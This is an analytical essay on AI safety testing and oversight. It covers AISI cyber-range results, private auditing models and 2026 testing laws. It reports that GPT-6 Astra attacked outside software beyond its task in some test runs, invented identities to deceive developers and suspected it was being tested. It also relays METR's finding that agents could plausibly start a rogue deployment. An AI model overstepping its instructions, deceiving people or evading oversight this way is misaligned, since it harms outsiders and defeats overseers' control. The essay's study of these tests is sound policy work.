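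The government said the report would become a regular publication, but AISI had listed no second edition by late October 2026. It published individual tests instead, and the most striking were about cyberattacks. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from about threefold to about sixfold. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

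The older ranges had no active defenders, and models were starting to complete them. So the institute spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which it expected to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in for the model to find. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two models had broken it.

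| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Newer Mythos version (May 2026) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Newer Mythos version (May 2026) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

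Whether it could do the same to a real company is much less certain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

- The models' safeguards were off.
- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no security team was watching or responding.
- One important set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
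- A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without any passwords.

The last of these is the most serious because getting inside is often much of the work. The institute plans to test both starting points in the next version.

The September test of GPT-6 Astra measured whether the model would attack outsiders without being told to. The institute gave it a hard security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk. Astra attacked open-source software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it invented identities to deceive the software's developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly, the number of runs with an attack fell to 2 of 500.

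At a rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one such attack over 1,000 similar jobs would be 98%. That calculation depends on how closely the simulation matches real use, and Astra often considered the possibility that it was in a simulation. In a separate set of tests, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

Later that month the institute published a higher figure. Astra completed its attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article doesn't explain the difference from the 12% in OpenAI's system card, so the two figures don't establish a trend. The comparison between models is more informative because it suggests that the newest of the three was the most likely to overstep.

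### What people did with the results

It is harder to find out what developers changed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, but it gives no specific examples. AISI links the improvement in biological safeguards to companies' extra training and monitoring, and to more work on finding and fixing bypasses. The institute did some of that work with the companies, but nobody has separated its contribution from theirs.

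When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it printed the institute's findings about the model in the system card. It also introduced a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and that can pause its work. The findings justify this sort of safeguard, but the company says that it based the monitor on one it already used internally and drew on its own experience with Astra to design it. The institute's test may have strengthened the case for the monitor without being the reason OpenAI introduced it.

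The effect on defenders is easier to see. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix security flaws within hours instead of days. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

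Defenders may not have long to prepare. The institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra during 2027. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so persuading OpenAI to improve its own safeguards mostly gives everyone else more time to prepare.

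### The American centre

The US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements let it test models before and after release and do research with the companies. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to match the Trump administration's AI plans. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from across the government can take part in the evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which works on AI and national security.

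The agreements allow classified tests, in which officials can use secret knowledge about weapons to write questions and mark answers without revealing it to the company or the public. But the secrecy also means that outsiders can't check the marking, and buyers may never hear the result.

Some of the centre's work is public. It and the UK institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. In July 2026 they found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. NIST gives understanding "the state of international AI competition" as one purpose of the May agreements. A government has good reasons to want to understand this competition, but that aim differs from protecting outsiders against harm from American models.

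### Money and staff

Britain spends about $80m (£60m) a year on its institute, roughly eight times the American centre's $10m for 2026. The British institute's £360m is a total for several years, so comparing it with a single year's American budget would make Britain's spending look 48 times as large. The total presumably includes money promised for the future, because it would last six years at £60m a year and the institute is only three years old.

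The computing for a test can be cheap. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the typical price. Even 300 runs, enough to show that a model's success rate is below 1% if they all fail, would cost about $50,000. Building the range took five months of skilled work, which cost far more, and the range did not last the year. An institute that has to keep replacing its tests therefore needs a steady supply of specialists more than it needs computers. The British institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and by December 2025 the government described its testing team as the largest of any state-backed AI body.

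Developers test on a larger scale than state institutes. OpenAI used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, for one part of its automated search for weaknesses in Astra's safeguards. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, or 4% of the American centre's budget for the year. The figure excludes salaries and the computing for the models used as attackers.

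## Whether private evaluators could do the work instead

According to premise 4, a public body can supply knowledge about AI safety better than private testers can on their own. Demsetz would have wanted to compare arrangements that could actually exist, and there are four main ones. A developer can test its own models or hire an outside evaluator. The state can license private companies to oversee developers, or it can do the testing itself.

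| | Who pays | Who grants access | Secrets the tester may see | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests itself | Developer | Nobody needs to | All of the company's, none of the state's | Developer, and anyone it tells |
| Developer brings in an evaluator | Developer, or donors if the evaluator is a non-profit | Developer | Whatever the two agree | Developer first, then the public in part |
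| State licenses private overseers | Developer | Developer, as a condition of the scheme | The company's, and the state's only with clearance | Overseer, developer and licensing agency |
| State tests directly | Taxpayers | Developer, under voluntary agreements | Classified knowledge, and whatever the company agrees to show | Developer and government, sometimes the public |

Developers would keep testing their own models under any of these arrangements because they need the results to build the next version, so the practical choice is what to add to self-testing.

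### When the audited company picks its auditor

The best evidence on who should pay evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Despite these rules, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.

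Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
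- A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so better incentives seem to explain the change, rather than better auditors.

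Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator had the power to act on them and was ready to do so. It saved its harshest penalties, such as closure or cutting off the electricity, for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, those known for leniency will still win business, and if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, auditors will skip them.

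Repeating an AI evaluation is harder than repeating a pollution reading. In Gujarat, everyone who took readings used the same equipment and procedures, and the second visit usually came within a couple of weeks. Two honest evaluators can get quite different scores from the same model if one is better at elicitation, so a gap between their scores is weaker evidence of cheating than a gap between pollution readings. But an evaluator can save the exact model version, the software and the full record of each run, which would let somebody else repeat the test under the same conditions, whereas a factory can't reproduce its past emissions for a second reading.

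Credit ratings went wrong in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which an internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. The monitoring team could see the problem, but its judgement didn't determine the rating. Another study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

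### Licensed private overseers

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a system that keeps the private companies but puts the state above them. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which their proposal would regulate. It would work like this:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
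2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods achieve that result.
3. It requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. They can choose which one, and switch later.
4. The regulator sets requirements, tests for compliance and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, because the government sets that.

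For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark give the example of biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts would license the companies whose testing "warrants high confidence" that a model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. They would also decide what counts as high confidence, and make the standard more specific as they learned.

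Hadfield and Clark argue mainly that a guaranteed market would attract investors and engineers to safety testing, and so produce better methods than a government would. They say publicly employed engineers lack the incentives and support for this kind of innovation. That seems too strong, since the UK institute has built widely shared testing software and some of the hardest cyber ranges. Their argument about variety is better, because a single institute may choose the wrong method, while five competing companies will probably try several. A private regulator could also hold licences from many countries, each with its own requirements, which would spare developers some duplicate testing.

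But there may be too few frontier AI companies for such a market. If three regulators shared six developers equally, each regulator would have two clients and would lose about half its income if one left, which would make it hard to be strict. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition is difficult to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate, and that regulators may help their clients cheat.

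Results are also hard to measure. A government can count car accidents to see which regulator's clients have too many, but it can't count biological attacks that haven't happened. Its experts would have to judge the quality of the tests instead, which takes much the same skill as running them. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical staff and enough money for oversight. As warnings, they cite the credit-rating agencies, which had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight, and America's aviation regulator, which had far too little money to supervise Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes.

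*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows much of this design but makes participation voluntary. Developers would join in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private oversight bodies that have technical credibility and are independent of industry.
2. A developer that opts in has to meet the safety and security standards of the body it chooses.
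3. The body audits the developer once a year.
4. In return, victims can't sue the developer in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the body can also withdraw it for breaking the standards.
6. The commission regularly reviews each body, and can revoke its licence for negligence.

The last step is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. If a body loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so a careful developer has a reason to avoid a lax body. This might work well with several bodies of similar size. But if nearly every developer used the same one, revoking its licence would expose almost the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might not dare to do it. Ball calls the mechanism "blunt"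 and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with the telephone. If somebody commits fraud by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company, because a company whose technology has so many uses would otherwise be liable for much of human wrongdoing. The protection would not apply if a model escaped from the developer's own computers and harmed people.

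This bargain depends on developers fearing lawsuits. Under current law they have little to fear in many cases of misuse, so the protection may be worth little and few may join. If legislators made liability stricter, as Weil wants, more developers would join, but outsiders would give up more valuable rights in exchange for the audits. Ball suggests a possible compromise in which the protection ends or weakens above a threshold, such as $500m of property damage. Victims of a catastrophe could then still sue, although the developer couldn't pay them in full.

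### Paying overseers to look

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to examine whether private regulators would test AI developers properly. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, which costs it 1 unit. In the main example, a regulator that invests catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, and one that doesn't invest never catches any. Developers see whether the regulator has invested before they decide how careful to be. In the most interesting case, they are careful only if it has.

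The government pays the regulator 1.2 per developer in one of two ways. With a "bounty", the government pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe developer. With a "vigilant" incentive, it always pays, but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe developer. The table shows what the regulator gains or loses when developers respond to its choice.

| | Regulator invests | Regulator doesn't invest |
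|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe developers, which sounds efficient but discourages investment in good tests. Good tests deter developers from cutting corners, so the regulator catches nobody and loses the money it invested. It then stops investing, and the developers go back to cutting corners. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator can earn money by deterring unsafe behaviour, and any payment above 1 makes the investment worthwhile.

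Reputation can work like a bounty too. If evaluators win new contracts mainly by exposing dangerous models, they will win fewer when every developer behaves well. Bova and colleagues recommend rewarding evaluators for truthful reports instead.

The vigilant incentive works only if the government can discover what the regulator missed. In AI, a missed danger might stay hidden for years or first appear as a disaster. Bova and colleagues therefore say the government must be able to monitor developers independently and know about cutting-edge systems. Like Hadfield and Clark's system, theirs needs capable people in government.

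Bova and colleagues also compare the private market with a government that regulates developers directly and is equally good at detecting unsafe behaviour. The government reduces risk more, because it never stops investing. But it slows developers down when the danger is small and society would gain more from speed. Private regulators do this less, because they give up when they can neither deter unsafe developers nor catch enough of them to get paid. Bova and colleagues count this as the market's main advantage.

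In their model, however, the advantage matters less as the harm to outsiders grows, and when the harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. So if premise 1 is right, the model gives a weaker reason to prefer private regulators. But the model assumes that the state is as good at detection as a private company, which is generous to the state, and many supporters of private oversight would reject that assumption.

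### Outside evaluators in 2026

None of these licensing systems existed for frontier AI by December 2026. Developers chose their own outside evaluators, including two non-profits that Hadfield and Clark name, METR and Apollo Research. Consulting firms also do some of this work. In 2023 Anthropic hired one, Gryphon Scientific, to study whether its models could help people make biological weapons faster. Private companies can therefore do some of the testing that DSIT considered a job for governments, but probably not the part that requires secret knowledge of real weapons programmes.

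METR's access has become unusually deep. For a report covering February and March 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. This access addresses one of the UK institute's complaints, that outsiders can't see how companies use their strongest models before release.

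The companies still controlled part of what the public learned. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to METR's account, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations, and approving evidence differs from approving conclusions. But readers who see only the approved evidence can't fully check whether the conclusions follow. Each company could also decline to take part next time.

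The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026, makes outside evaluation an expected practice. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
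- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The third layer leaves most of the important choices to the companies. The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. The auditor reports to the board committee, which is better than reporting to the managers it is checking, but the committee is still part of the company. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning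 these measures into law.

Illinois has passed a law requiring frontier-model developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to get an independent audit every year from January 2028, the first requirement of its kind in the United States. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains the rules. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

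These rules are stronger than the accord's, but they keep the main weakness of Gujarat's old system, because the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Even if an auditor's fee doesn't depend on this year's result, the auditor may worry about getting next year's contract. The ban on financial interests doesn't remove that worry, and Gujarat's formal safeguards didn't either.

The audit is also narrower than a model test. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass while releasing a dangerous model. The maximum penalty for skipping the audit is $1m the first time and $3m after that, according to the act's text from the Illinois General Assembly. For a company of this size, that may be less than a thorough audit would cost.

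There may not be many suitable auditors. Latham & Watkins note that financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the field has about a year and a half to prepare before the start date.

### What each side does better

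The state's clearest advantage over private evaluators is classified knowledge. Some could get security clearances, but the government would still have to decide what to tell them, and would probably have to help write and mark the test. Even Ball, who prefers private oversight, lists giving models to the government for national security testing among the safeguards a good system should encourage.

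A state institute also doesn't depend on client fees, but this advantage is limited as long as access is voluntary. METR and the UK institute both need developers to invite them back, and an evaluator can lose access for an unwelcome report even if the developer doesn't pay it. In Gujarat's new system, by contrast, plants couldn't turn their auditors away.

Private evaluators can pay more than most governments and can hire people who don't want to work for one. Hadfield and Clark treat recruitment as one of the main obstacles to direct state regulation. But the best candidates often come from the companies being tested. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Ball suggests making overseers' staff sell their shares in AI developers, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the overseers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. A strict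 cap would exclude some of the expertise that makes private overseers attractive.

It is less clear that private evaluators would be faster. A private company can hire people and change its methods without waiting for a public budget, but the UK institute also moved quickly with Mythos. Variety is a stronger reason to involve private evaluators, because nobody yet knows which tests are best.

### Dividing the work

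In a mixed system, private evaluators could do most of the work, examining developers' internal controls and running the tests that don't require classified information. Government testers, whether civil servants or staff of a federally funded research centre, would run the classified tests and check a sample of the private results.

The Illinois act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it by paying fees to a state agency. If legislators let the agency collect more, it could choose the auditors and pay them itself, as the central fund did in Gujarat. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer reward an auditor for being lenient. An insurer could also choose and pay the evaluator, but only if it had enough money at stake to care about the result.

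Repeating some of the tests need not cost much, because a test can be cheap to run again once somebody has built it, as the $168 runs of Zero Energy showed. If a private evaluator reports ten false results and a state institute repeats each result with a 20% chance, as in Gujarat, the chance that it repeats at least one of the false ones is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The institute would not always recognise a false result, because of the differences in elicitation, but an evaluator that could lose its licence would be taking a serious risk by reporting them.

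A mixed system like this satisfies a weaker version of premise 4. The state needs people who could run the tests, even if private evaluators run most of them. Without those people, it can't tell a good evaluator from a lenient one, and all three proposals for private oversight rely on it to do that. The state also needs access to the models. In Gujarat, the second team could arrive at a factory unannounced, but neither the UK institute nor the US centre can repeat a test on an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

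## What legal power a state test should carry

A developer can deny a state institute access to an unreleased model and can ignore the results of any test it allows. Legislators could change both by giving the test more legal power. The table shows four levels of legal power, each of which adds to the one above it.

| Level | What the state can do | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
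| Testing by invitation | Test the models that developers offer | Some of the ignorance about models | Testers depend on developers' goodwill |
| Duty to give access | Test any model above a threshold | Dangers that developers hide or prefer not to look for | Staff, computing power, and the risk of leaks |
| Duty to fix | Order a developer to repair what the test finds | Harm to outsiders, if a repair exists | Officials may order the wrong repair |
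| Licence | Keep a model off the market until it passes | Harm to outsiders, even if nobody knows of a repair | Some safe models come late or never |

### What each level changes

The hypothetical safeguard discussed earlier costs $12 per subscription and spares outsiders $50 of expected harm, but buyers would pay only $2 for it. If testing is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline. Under a duty to give access, the developer can't decline, so officials learn that the safeguard is missing, but the developer still has no reason to add it. Under a duty to fix, officials can order the developer to add it, which leaves society $40 better off per subscription.

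Such an order also works on a developer that could never pay for a disaster. The $800bn company that turned down a $1bn precaution, for example, would only have to pay the $1bn. A duty to fix can therefore avoid the judgment-proof problem, as long as disobeying costs more than the repair. A $1m fine like the one in Illinois would be too small. A duty that binds every developer also makes racing less rewarding, since no rival can get ahead by skipping the repair.

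The difference between a duty to fix and a licence matters most when the state doesn't yet know whether a model is safe. The developer can release the model under a duty to fix unless a test has found a problem, but under a licence it has to wait for a good result. A licence is therefore most useful for dangers that nobody knows how to fix, and for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

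Licensing will block some safe models because they fail the test. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 8 of them but also fails 50 safe ones. Only about one refusal in seven would be correct. If each mistaken refusal costs society $500m, the mistakes cost $25bn, so licensing is worthwhile only if the dangerous models it blocks would have done more than about $3.1bn of damage each, on average. With a test this accurate, licensing would be worthwhile to prevent a pandemic but not to prevent everyday chatbot errors. Mistakes cost less under a duty to fix, because the developer can add an unnecessary safeguard and still release the model.

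### Voluntary testing in the United States

AI testing in the United States is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework for it. Developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order rules out using the framework as a basis for compulsory licensing or preclearance. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days of access, and Mondaq describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

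The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the framework. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell which models the framework should have covered.

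An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to share it only with participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The framework covers only closed models, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), so it leaves out the open-weight models for which testing before release matters most.

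Officials also told the US centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Tests under this framework can therefore inform officials and the developer but give buyers very little information.

Mondaq suggests that taking part in state testing could be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that declined would risk damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House sees its model as a security risk.

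The government had shown in June that it could restrict access to AI models without a testing law. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer in response. It said officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the risk was no different from that of models already on sale, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). That month the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

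The American government can already force a model off the market, which is as drastic as refusing a licence. It has done so without a published standard, a set procedure or a deadline. A testing law could restrain the government as well as developers by specifying what evidence officials need before they stop a release and how a company can appeal.

### How Britain lost access to a model

Britain has no legal power to make a developer submit a model for testing, so the UK institute depends entirely on voluntary agreements, which came under strain in autumn 2026. A parliamentary committee asked for a dedicated British AI bill in September 2026, but by December Burnham had indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

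On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. For the first time, the UK institute did not get to test one of the company's models before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some of these officials suspected the American government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, though this was unconfirmed. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access for partners at home and abroad.

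The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the official said the White House wanted time to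 secure American systems before partners got access.

If that was the policy for every model, it still allowed Britain to test Astra before release. The White House may have cared mainly about going first. But if American testing takes up most of the time before a release, Britain could end up testing the model after criminals have it.

In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing "the latest generation of models". He named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the institute ever got access to Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely. The Indian Express reports that Narayan was confident testing would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

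Voluntary testing thus survived, but with a gap of at least one important model. Nothing suggests that Britain lost access because the institute had tested badly or upset Anthropic. The American government may have asked for the delay, or Anthropic may have been cautious on its own, since the June export controls had just shown the risk of sharing a model with foreigners. In either case, the institute's good relationship with the developer was not enough to guarantee access, because a third party could overrule the developer.

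### What a country without major developers can compel

A British law requiring access to models would probably not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. A country can make testing a condition of selling a model to its people, but Anthropic wasn't selling this one in Britain. The law would also have been hard to enforce against a company whose own government objected. Yet if criminals stole the model, or if it escaped its developer's control, people in Britain could suffer as much as Americans. Premise 1 also applies across borders, because some of the outsiders live in countries that can neither tax the developer nor regulate its laboratory.

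For models on sale, a country's bargaining power depends on how much developers earn there. If a developer earns $300m a year in a country and expects compulsory early access to cost it $400m in delays, leaks and disputes with the US government, it will leave the market. If it earns $3bn, it will probably comply.

The European Union has the larger market and has used it to claim much stronger powers. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and ask for access, including to source code. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a large-scale risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher.

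The Office can use these powers to make developers give it access and fix problems, but developers don't need its approval before a release, so the powers are not a licensing system. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and it set August 2026 as the start date for fining their developers, so the threat of a fine has had little time to change behaviour. By September 2026 the EU had also agreed to scale back rules similar to those OpenAI wanted in America, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

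Britain has less to bargain with, but it has some options. It could require access to models on sale in Britain, which would at least protect it against a developer that lost interest in being tested. It could seek an agreement with the American government that secures its place in the queue, since the obstacle reportedly lay there. The institute can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, although these trail the best closed models by some months. Its best asset may be its skill, because American officials and companies have a reason to share models with a foreign tester that finds flaws they missed. They would lose that reason if the institute fell behind.

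### Bills before Congress

Since most frontier developers are American, Congress could do more than any other legislature to make testing compulsory. The proposals before it in 2026 covered the full range of legal power a state test could carry.

| Proposal | Power it would create | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Access for the NSA, and a duty to fix | Introduced on 10 November 2026 and sent to two House committees |
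| Obernolte's bill on the US centre | A permanent legal basis for the centre | Approved by the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders to stop a model | Introduced in June 2026, with 11 co-sponsors by November |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A ban on releasing a model outside a federal testing programme | Introduced in 2025 |
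| Cantwell's framework | Continuous testing, with penalties undecided | Published in October 2026 without the text of a bill |

The American AI Security Act, proposed by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release and again after any substantial change, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would test whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk.

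That last rule separates the bill from a licence, because silence from the government counts as permission. It limits how long developers have to wait, but it also means that a shortage of testers would weaken the law even if no one voted to repeal it. If the 30 days started when a developer first notified the NSA, a slow handover of documents could use them up. It would be safer to start counting only once the testers had everything they needed.

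Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to put the US centre into law so that an administration could no longer close it without Congress. The House Science Committee unanimously approved his bill, which would authorise $20m a year through 2032, twice the centre's 2026 budget. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100m, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

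Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power would suit a model already attacking other people's computers. It would be harder to use against a model that could help a terrorist at some unknown time, because the danger might be grave but not imminent.

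The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further. According to Biometric Update, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request, and could not release a covered model without complying. This is close to a licence, though developers would be barred from releasing a model for refusing to take part, not for doing badly in the test.

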